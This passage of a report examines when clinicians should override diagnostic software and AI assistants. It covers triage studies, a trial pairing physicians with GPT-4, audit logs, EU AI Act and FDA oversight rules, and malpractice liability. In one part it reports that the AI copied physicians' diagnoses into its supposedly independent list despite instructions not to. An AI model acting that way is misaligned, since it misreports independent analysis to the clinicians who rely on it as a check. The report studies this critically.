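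A threefold spread means that some nurses were sending too many callers to services, or others too few, or both. The study can't show which, because it had no information on how ill the callers were or what happened to them. Overrides may not explain the whole spread, since nurses could also differ in how they asked the questions. The choice of software may matter too. *NHS Direct* tested consistency between four programs by having nurses assess 119 scenarios based on low-priority ambulance calls. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.375 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

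In *Nurses' use of computerised clinical decision support systems*, Dowding (2009) looked at four sites in the English health service, including an anticoagulation team, and found that nurses routinely overrode the software's recommendations. Dowding warns that this could increase variation or errors, which the software was supposed to reduce. But variation alone doesn't prove harm, because good overrides also make results less uniform when patients differ in ways the software ignores.

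### Dispatchers and triage nurses

Emergency dispatchers work with a stricter script, the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which turns a caller's answers into a response level. The levels include Alpha, Charlie, Delta and Echo, in rising order of urgency. In *Green vs. Yellow*, Braunschweiger describes how a dispatcher can select a higher level on the screen if the planned response seems inadequate. In his example, the protocol codes a caller's mild headache as Alpha, but the caller adds that he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when he gets such headaches, which calls for a Charlie response. Many ambulance services don't let their dispatchers raise the level.

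Jeff Clawson and colleagues tested such overrides in 2007 using a year of records from the London Ambulance Service. They compared calls that dispatchers had raised from Charlie to Delta with calls left at Charlie, checking how often the crew found a cardiac arrest or judged the patient ill enough for an emergency run to hospital. Both outcomes should have been more common in the raised calls if dispatchers could recognise sicker patients, but there was no significant difference. The same was true of calls raised to Echo. The abstract, reprinted in HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS; Unusual DNR Orders; 'Vertical' Response Times* (2007), concludes that the study contradicts the belief that dispatchers can accurately perceive when a call needs a higher priority.

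That conclusion is too strong for the data. For emergency runs to hospital, the odds ratio between raised and unraised Charlie calls was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.33, which is consistent with no difference but also with more than double the odds. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from 0 to 41, which rules out almost nothing. The outcome is also a poor test of some good overrides. The dispatcher would have been right to hurry the crew to the man with the headache even if he was awake and stable when they arrived.

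The researchers also had an interest in the protocol. Four of the five, including Clawson, later signed a letter defending it, *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025), in which the six signatories call themselves the protocol's stewards. This doesn't make the result wrong, but an independent study with many more overrides would be more persuasive.

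Evidence from hospital triage is more favourable to overrides and covers more cases. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 adult visits to an emergency department that used a computerised version of the Canadian Triage Acuity Scale, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Nurses changed the computer's level in 19,566 visits (8.5%), usually to a more urgent one. Among these changed visits, patients whom nurses placed in levels 4 and 5 had fewer admissions, intensive-care consultations and deaths than those whom the computer had placed there, so the nurses had moved some of the sicker patients out of the least urgent groups.

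This is good evidence that the nurses noticed something the computer missed. It is weaker evidence that the patients benefited, because the study compares two ways of sorting the same people and doesn't show what would have happened if they had been treated at the urgency level the computer assigned. A more urgent label may also lead doctors to admit a patient, which would make the nurse's decision look correct, though this explanation is less plausible for deaths.

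Nurses also seem to have improved the sorting in *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma*, although they intervened much less. They changed the level for 1,144 of 45,364 injured children (2.5%), so even perfect overrides could have made only a small difference overall. The share of children in the most urgent level who were hospitalised rose from 44.6% to 51.1%, and the share who had emergency surgery rose from 16.8% to 19.3%. Results in the middle levels hardly changed.

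These nurses' results may differ from the London dispatchers' because the nurses could see their patients. A nurse at a triage desk can notice that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe, while a dispatcher has little beyond the answers that the protocol already uses. This explanation fits the results, but nobody tested it directly, and the hospital studies also had far more data.

Repeated overrides can reveal a fault in the program. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, a test of a triage tool for ambulance crews, raters raised the triage level by hand in 199 of 1,010 assessments of written cases (19.7%). The rate was 0% in some cases and 72.7% in one. When most raters depart from a rule in the same case, the rule probably needs changing, which would help every later patient. But in several of the cases with many overrides, the raters' final choices were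 spread over three or more levels, so they disagreed about the correct level even though they agreed that the rule was wrong.

### When the AI goes first and when the physician does

A clinician can only correct an assistant's errors if some of her judgement is independent of it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters who analyses the case first. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in training, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's suggested diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other group answered using ordinary references such as medical databases, pasted the case and their answers into the program, and could then revise their answers. The program also compared the physician's analysis with its own and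 gave criticisms of each diagnosis.

| How the case was analysed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median. The scores are marks for reasoning, diagnosis and next steps, so they are not the share of cases diagnosed correctly.)

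Both ways of using the AI were clearly better than ordinary references. The 3-point difference between them was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI alone did not differ significantly from the physicians who used it. So the physicians' freedom to disagree with the AI had no measurable benefit over accepting its answers, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, so a small gain or loss is possible. The researchers didn't count how often physicians overrode the AI, so the scores can't be put into the formula.

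Physicians in the group that answered first could then revise their answers in light of the AI's recommendations, which is the reverse of overriding the AI. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases, by a total of 102 marks. It fell in 12 cases, by a total of 13 marks, even though the advice was given in good faith and came from a strong program. Nearly all the physicians said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

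In their final decisions on the diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) than those who answered first. A possible reason is that physicians anchored on the AI's answer override fewer of its errors but also fewer of its correct results. By the formula, the second effect can easily be larger with an AI that scores 87%. The trials described earlier, which planted errors in the advice, show that the same habit does harm when the AI is wrong.

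The AI was also less independent when physicians answered first. Everett and colleagues compared its output with and without the physician's answers in 58 matched cases. Its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them, compared with 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers did not prevent this. Lopez and colleagues found the same kind of copying in newer models.

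A physician could avoid this by writing down an answer but giving the AI only the case, though the trial had no such group. Six physicians in the group that answered first departed from the procedure, some by pasting in only the case, but they were too few to show whether this helped. It would probably add little time, since answering before the AI took about a minute longer per case than answering after it (688 seconds compared with 631), and the difference was not statistically significant.

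In one exchange from the trial, the AI described a patient as having a fever, and a physician pointed out that the case didn't report one. The AI then acknowledged that 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) is below the usual threshold. Anyone who checks the record can make this kind of override without an independent diagnosis.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant benefit. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in this one, so experience may explain part of the improvement. The physicians could reject a conclusion or a next step, but they had no interview to redirect because the written cases included the history, examination and test results from the start.

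### Free override or restraint

The strongest argument for letting clinicians override freely is that every program leaves something out. The caller with the headache had a risk that the protocol's questions didn't cover, and the chest-pain table has no column for a heart attack. Improving the program's arithmetic wouldn't fix either problem. Braunschweiger points out that dispatch software also can't account for what a particular ambulance service has available, so a dispatcher may need to override a code even when it describes the patient correctly.

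However, a protocol draws on far more patients than any one clinician remembers. Angelo Salvucci, the medical director of two Californian ambulance agencies, makes this argument in his comment on the London study for HMP Global Learning Network, and compares protocols to strict procedures in aviation. A clinician who overrides because of a recent memorable case gives one patient more weight than thousands. Scripts also protect patients who play down their symptoms. *A qualitative study of employees' opinions on establishing a generic call-centre* cites research suggesting that mandatory decision support may identify such patients, although some staff feared that it would send people who exaggerate to unnecessary appointments.

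These arguments apply to different kinds of override. Clinicians have good reason to depart from the program when they have information it lacks, and the hospital triage studies fit this. When they have the same information but weigh it differently, overriding helps only if they weigh it better than the program does, and the evidence that they do is weak. The London dispatchers showed no such ability, although the study was too small to rule it out. Physicians who edited g-AMIE's lists of diagnoses, working from the transcript, made them worse more often than better.

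When the program can accept such information, entering it is better than overriding the result. In the headache case the program can't accept it, so overriding is the only option.

The direction of an override also matters, but the formula leaves it out because it counts every error equally. At the 5% testing threshold calculated earlier, a doctor who orders scans against the assistant's advice does more good than harm if more than 1 in 20 of those patients has an embolism, even if most of the scans find nothing. A doctor who cancels scans that the assistant recommends has to be right more than 95% of the time to do more good than harm.

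This supports the sites that let nurses upgrade but not downgrade. However, staff at those sites can't correct a program that is too cautious, and busy services fill up with people who don't need them. In the survey by O'Cathain and colleagues, 75% of the NHS 24 nurses agreed that it was important not to overload busy services, and 68% disagreed that it was better to send 100 patients unnecessarily than to leave one at home who needed care. A ban on downgrading may also encourage nurses to steer the questions instead. Allowing a downgrade after a second clinician agrees would keep the decision visible but take more staff time.

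Adding a question is usually safer than replacing one. A doctor who looks at the patient's legs and then lets the assistant continue loses a few seconds if she was wrong. If she looks at the legs instead of asking the assistant's next question, she may miss an answer that mattered. No study described here measured this difference, but it follows because an added question leaves the other evidence in place, provided the interview doesn't reach its question limit.

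### What stronger models change

Much of this evidence is old. In 2001, NHS Direct replaced the three programs from the interviews, and the London study dates from 2007, though Everett and colleagues enrolled their physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The age matters if assistants have since become more accurate, because clinicians would then have fewer errors to correct and more correct results to wrongly override. To break even with an assistant that is right in 90% of cases, the clinician in the first example would have to override only about 4% of its correct results, down from 10%.

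The effect of overrides depends on the model's accuracy in the task at hand. On the exam-style cases in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, GPT-5 was right 97.5% of the time with the full record and 78.0% after an interview. With the same habits, our clinician would lower its accuracy by about 7 points when it has the full record and raise it by 0.4 points after an interview. A trial that gives the model a complete written case can therefore make overrides look less useful than they would be during an interview. Interviews are still difficult for newer models such as GPT-5.6, as the tests with more than one disease showed.

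A stronger model may also change which errors remain. If it weighs findings better, a larger share of its mistakes will come from findings it never received, and a clinician can supply those even if she is not the better diagnostician. But its errors may become harder to notice, because they will be rarer and come with more plausible explanations. The clinician would then override fewer of them, and the formula would give a worse result even if her corrections were as good as before.

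A hospital that replaces its model can't assume that the balance of helpful and harmful overrides will stay the same. It would have to count both again, separately for added findings, changed questions and rejected conclusions, because the new model may make one kind of override more useful and another less useful.

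## Who answers for the diagnosis: records, liability and regulation

A hospital can count helpful and harmful overrides only if someone records them. The record also matters after a wrong diagnosis, when the patient, the hospital and perhaps a court want to know who made the mistake. A signature under the diagnosis shows who approved it, but the mistake may have happened several steps earlier.

### What the record has to contain

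Suppose the chest-pain patient answers the assistant's questions from home. Dr A watches and can add questions, and Dr B later reads and signs the result. The next day the patient turns out to have an embolism. This invented log comes from version 4.2 of the software, which stops asking questions at 95%.

| Time | Assistant proposed | What happened | Finding recorded | Embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
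| 9:02 | Ask about fever | Assistant asked | No fever (patient: "no") | 10.0% → 11.9% |
| 9:03 | Ask if the chest is tender | Assistant asked | Tender (patient: "yes, very") | 11.9% → 1.8% |
| 9:04 | Stop, muscle or rib pain at 96.9% | Dr A overrode the stop and asked about swollen legs. Reason: "possible clot" | No swelling (patient: "no worse than usual") | 1.8% → 1.1% |
| 9:06 | Stop | Dr A accepted | None | 1.1% |
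| 9:40 | None | Dr B signed "muscle or rib pain" | None | 1.1% |

An investigator who saw only the last line of the log would start with Dr B. The full log shows that Dr A asked the right question and that the assistant recorded the wrong answer. "No worse than usual" can describe a leg that is always swollen, and a recorded swelling would have raised the probability of embolism to 12.8%, above the 5% testing threshold. Dr A could have noticed the error at 9:04, and Dr B at 9:40 if the screen showed him the patient's words.

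The same signature could also have ended three quite different interviews.

| What happened | What the log would show | Where to look for the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked about the legs | A stop at 96.9% and no leg question | The stopping rule, and whoever accepted the stop |
| The assistant proposed the leg question and the doctor skipped it | A proposed question with no answer, and her reason | The doctor's override |
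| The patient's legs were normal | The question and a correct answer | Possibly nowhere |

The last of these is common. With the numbers used throughout this report, 11 of every 18 patients who have an embolism and give the first two answers have normal legs.

The log shows who chose each question by recording both the one proposed and the one asked. It also records the probabilities before and after each entry, which show how much the entry affected the diagnosis. When somebody changes a finding, the log should keep the old value, the new one, the person's name and the time, because otherwise a corrected record looks as if it had always been correct. The log should also include the software version, because developers often replace models, as Google did halfway through AMIE's trial, and without a version number nobody could tell which model had produced a poor question.

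With a Bayesian program, an investigator can repeat the calculation from the logged findings. A language model may answer the same text differently the next day, so the log has to store the model's output. The log should also store the model's list of diagnoses from before the clinician gave an opinion, since these models tend to copy that opinion.

Even a complete log records only what people entered, so hidden overrides like those at NHS Direct would not show up. Asking for a reason at every override may also backfire if busy clinicians type "clinical judgement" each time. A short menu, with options such as "new information", "patient misunderstood" and "software can't record this", would take less time to fill in and make the reasons easier to count.

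### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 covers human oversight of them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

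- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

The fourth power clearly covers rejecting a diagnosis, though how it applies to a question is less clear. The Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations and content as outputs, so a question to a patient is probably an output that the overseer must be able to override. But Article 14 does not expressly require the assistant to accept a different question and recalculate. A design that only lets a physician halt the chat, as in AMIE's trial, could arguably comply.

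Stopping an interview safely has to include somebody who takes over. A machine tool is in a "safe state" once it stops moving, but ending the chat doesn't make a patient with chest pain safe.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. The studies described earlier suggest that one way to test oversight is to plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. Article 14 doesn't prescribe this test. It generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

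### Logs and the hospital's duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring of the system after its release, and allow the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). The article doesn't list the events that a diagnostic assistant should record, so a developer could log every question asked and its answer, leave out the questions that doctors replaced, and still claim to have met these purposes.

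Article 26 applies to "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, manage its input data and keep the logs for at least six months. The duty to keep logs covers those under the hospital's control, and other laws can require a longer period, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

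Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs that may be needed to investigate a missed diagnosis. Some patients learn of the error only when the disease has progressed, and malpractice claims often begin years after the consultation. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might then have only the signature as a record.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* argues that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. Proof would consist of a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

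### When the EU rules start to apply

These duties do not yet bind diagnostic assistants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and sets these dates:

| System | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
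| Medical devices that need assessment by an outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An assistant that triages emergency patients and is also a medical device belongs in both of the first two rows. Under the regulation, it follows the assessment procedure for devices, but the list of dates doesn't specify which date applies to a system in both rows. A cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date.

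The exemption for systems already on the market could last a long time, because a company that lawfully sells one copy of its assistant before the date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. But if switching to a new language model counts as a significant change in design, few assistants built on language models will stay exempt for long.

Most diagnostic software will fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a device is high-risk when EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of medical software that uses AI. Some of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside these rules. A fixed rule tree may also fall outside them, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes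 rules written by people. Programs that reason from encoded knowledge, as HEAD-ASP does with the headache criteria, are closer to the kind of software the Act covers.

The industry wanted device law alone to govern medical AI. The final text made that change only for machinery, so makers of medical devices have to satisfy both sets of rules. However, the European Union also let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and required it to specify those cases by 2 August 2027. This power covers Articles 9 to 15, including those on logs and human oversight. It doesn't cover Article 26, which sets out hospitals' duties, so those duties would remain in any case.

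In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of device law under which the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. The trade association MedTech Europe considers the revision critical for addressing concerns that the Omnibus left unresolved. If the revision passes in that form, a doctor's power to override a diagnostic assistant will depend mainly on what device law requires of the manufacturer.

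The Omnibus also softened a duty concerning staff understanding of AI, which already applied to every AI system. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change Article 14's separate reference to automation bias.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the first issue is whether the assistant is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the current version of this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January.

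Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as symptoms and records. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it must also support a health professional or give recommendations to one, and it must let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

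To meet the last criterion, the software should describe its inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language, according to The National Law Review. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that it should give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out what is known and unknown. In the chest-pain case, for example, the clinician needs to see that the legs were not examined.

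The 2026 guidance is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. Hooper Lundy reports that such software used to fall outside the exclusion, but the FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An assistant that recommends one next question instead of a ranked list might benefit, although a ranked list would show the clinician more of the other questions she could ask.

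Urgency still counts against the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved this point to the criterion on independent review because a clinician who needs advice immediately may be unable to check its basis. The guidance doesn't define which decisions are time-critical, though those about chest pain in an emergency department would be obvious candidates. The National Law Review observes that many health care settings could qualify, and that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

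None of this was written for sequences of questions, so how it applies to diagnostic assistants is partly guesswork. A program such as ACTMED, which recommends the next test to a clinician and shows its simulated results, could reasonably be considered reviewable. An assistant that gives patients a list of possible diagnoses, as AMIE did, falls outside the exclusion as written, which covers only recommendations to professionals. Covington notes that the guidance still doesn't address software for patients. Whether the FDA would require authorisation for a particular product also depends on other policies.

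g-AMIE is harder to place, because it questions the patient but shows its diagnosis only to the physician who signs it off. She can review the basis of the diagnosis in the transcript. She can't review findings that g-AMIE never asked for, and "independent" review then means checking the software's reasoning against evidence that the software selected. The criterion suits an assistant whose user can go back to the patient much better than one whose user sees only the record.

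The criterion also depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on how many errors clinicians catch. If a developer persuades the FDA that clinicians can review the basis of the software's recommendations, the software is not a device and avoids FDA review, which leaves the clinician's own check as one of the few safeguards.

### Liability for following the assistant and for rejecting it

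*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool was right.

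In malpractice cases, courts generally judge a doctor by what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Whether the doctor followed or rejected the software's advice does not by itself settle whether they were negligent. Much therefore depends on what judges and jurors consider reasonable. Two experiments have tested this with members of the public.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and participants judged how reasonable the doctor's decision was. They judged doctors who gave standard treatment more favourably when the AI had recommended it than when the doctors had rejected other advice.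 When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave doctors no comparable protection.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants read about a radiologist who was sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, about 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

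Telling participants about the AI's mistakes reduced this effect. When they also learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, about 49% sided with the patient, even though the AI had been right in this case. The reduction was much smaller in the lung-cancer story. A doctor who rejects an assistant's advice would therefore want the record to include the software version and its known error rates, which help explain why disagreeing was reasonable at the time.

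These participants read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, all of which could change the result. Neither experiment tested a case in which a doctor replaced the assistant's question. A log that reads "assistant proposed checking the legs, doctor skipped" might look even worse to a jury than a disagreement over an image, because the check would have taken seconds.

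Lawsuits also give a lopsided picture of overrides, because the ones that help patients would not reach a court. In the earlier example, the assistant was right in 80% of cases. Of every 100 patients, the clinician's overrides saved 6 from a wrong diagnosis, and about 20 ended up with one. In 6 of those 20 cases, the record would show that she had overruled software that was right, which is the situation participants judged most harshly.

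A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the assistant even when she doubts it, and to depart from it mainly by ordering more tests. That may protect her, but unnecessary tests can do patients more harm than good.

Court decisions offer little guidance so far. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found so few decisions about AI that they drew mainly on cases about older software. Article 14 gives overseers the means to override, and the FDA's guidance encourages independent judgement, but neither protects a doctor from a claim if her override turns out to be wrong. SB 1188, a Texas law in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, but gives them no matching protection.

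Developers in the EU face more liability than before. The Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective assistant doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The developer owes the patient the same amount even if a doctor contributed to the harm, though the doctor may also be liable under national law. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

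### Whether the clinician should remain accountable

Medicine has traditionally held the licensed clinician responsible for the diagnosis, whatever tools she used. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took this position on AI in 2024. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists, acknowledges that most current frameworks, including its own, rely on a human clinician who supervises the output and approves it.

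There are good reasons to hold the clinician responsible. Unlike the developer, the clinician can examine the patient's legs. Patients also need an identifiable person who has a duty to them, since the developer could otherwise blame the hospital's settings while the hospital blames the developer's model. And a clinician who answers for the result has a reason to check it.

Toro-Tobon argues that the "clinician in the loop" arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they are also expected to detect errors in systems whose workings they can't see. In a *Lancet* viewpoint quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call this oversight "symbolic rather than substantive", because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory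 approval.

*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim that responsibility makes people check. The paper discusses digital scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and argues that being formally responsible for a risk is different from effectively controlling it. It cites research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a viable remedy for overreliance on automation. Scribes are promoted as saving time, which makes overreliance worse because careful checking then looks like a waste of the time saved.

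Their paper is a commentary without new data, and the problem it describes is in some ways milder than the one here. A doctor who reviews a scribe's note attended the consultation and may remember what the patient said, while a doctor who reviews an assistant's interview was not there. The g-AMIE study supports the paper's point about accountability, since the researchers told its reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient's outcome, and they still let many errors through. However, the study was a simulation, and real liability might have made the reviewers more careful.

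The two sides disagree mostly about what clinicians can fairly answer for, and less about whether they should answer for anything. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a comment in which Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene.

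The studies of diagnostic assistants rarely met all four conditions. AMIE's supervisors could not replace a question, the nurses who relayed questions about vertigo could not reword one, and some of the clinicians who saw AMIE's patients could not read its summary first. It would be unfair to blame any of these people for a question the assistant never asked, unless they had a separate chance to ask it.

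The conditions can also count against the clinician. In the invented log, Dr A knew about the risk of a clot, had the patient online and had already overridden the stop. If the patient's ambiguous reply was on her screen, she had everything she needed to ask again.

### Proposals for sharing responsibility

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Price divides the work of governing medical AI by where it can happen. Regulators or national accreditation bodies can do some of it centrally. Hospitals have to do some of it locally, because software that works elsewhere may fail with their own patients and routines. A large part is left to individual clinicians, who are supposed to know both the patient and the setting.

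According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, supported by onboarding, training and continued monitoring. Preston and colleagues similarly ask organisations that rely on review to decide when it happens, how much time it gets and what information the reviewer sees, and to treat it as safety-critical work in its own right.

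For a diagnostic assistant, these proposals suggest dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. The details below are inferred from the proposals and do not describe existing law.

| Party | Controls | Would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Questions, list of diagnoses, stopping rule, interpretation of replies, log | A dangerous disease missing from the list, a misread reply, a screen that hides what nobody asked |
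| Hospital | Choice of product, local testing, staffing, time for review, storage of logs | An assistant used on unsuitable patients, reviews with too little time, deleted logs |
| Clinician | Her own questions and examination, the findings she enters, her overrides | A false finding, an unreasonable override, a visible warning that she ignored |

If nobody asked about the legs because the assistant stopped at 96.9%, the developer would bear most of the responsibility for choosing a stopping rule that ignores the danger of the remaining diagnoses. The hospital would share that responsibility if it had set the 95% threshold. If the doctor skipped a leg question that the assistant had proposed, she would be mainly responsible. The misread reply in the log is the hardest case, because the developer's software made the mistake and Dr A had a fair chance to correct it.

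A patient shouldn't have to wait while the three parties argue about their shares. One remedy is to let the patient claim the full amount from any of them and leave the parties to divide it among themselves, using the log as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) discusses other options, including contracts in which one party agrees to cover another's losses, and compensation schemes that don't require proof of fault. A no-fault scheme would pay patients faster and make doctors less afraid to override. It would also weaken the financial pressure on developers to fix a bad stopping rule, unless their contributions to the scheme rose with the number of errors.

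Contracts can also put liability on the wrong party. A developer with a strong market position may insist that the hospital accept all liability for clinical use, and the hospital may have little choice. The hospital should at least obtain access to complete logs in return, since without them it would pay for errors it couldn't trace.

In the longer term, Price wants regulators and medical organisations to evaluate AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision, including in places with few medical staff. An assistant that passed such an evaluation would not depend on a tired reviewer for its safety, and its developer would find it hard to blame a reviewer for its errors. The standard would have to be much higher than for an assistant that advises a doctor, and cover the interview as well as the final answer.
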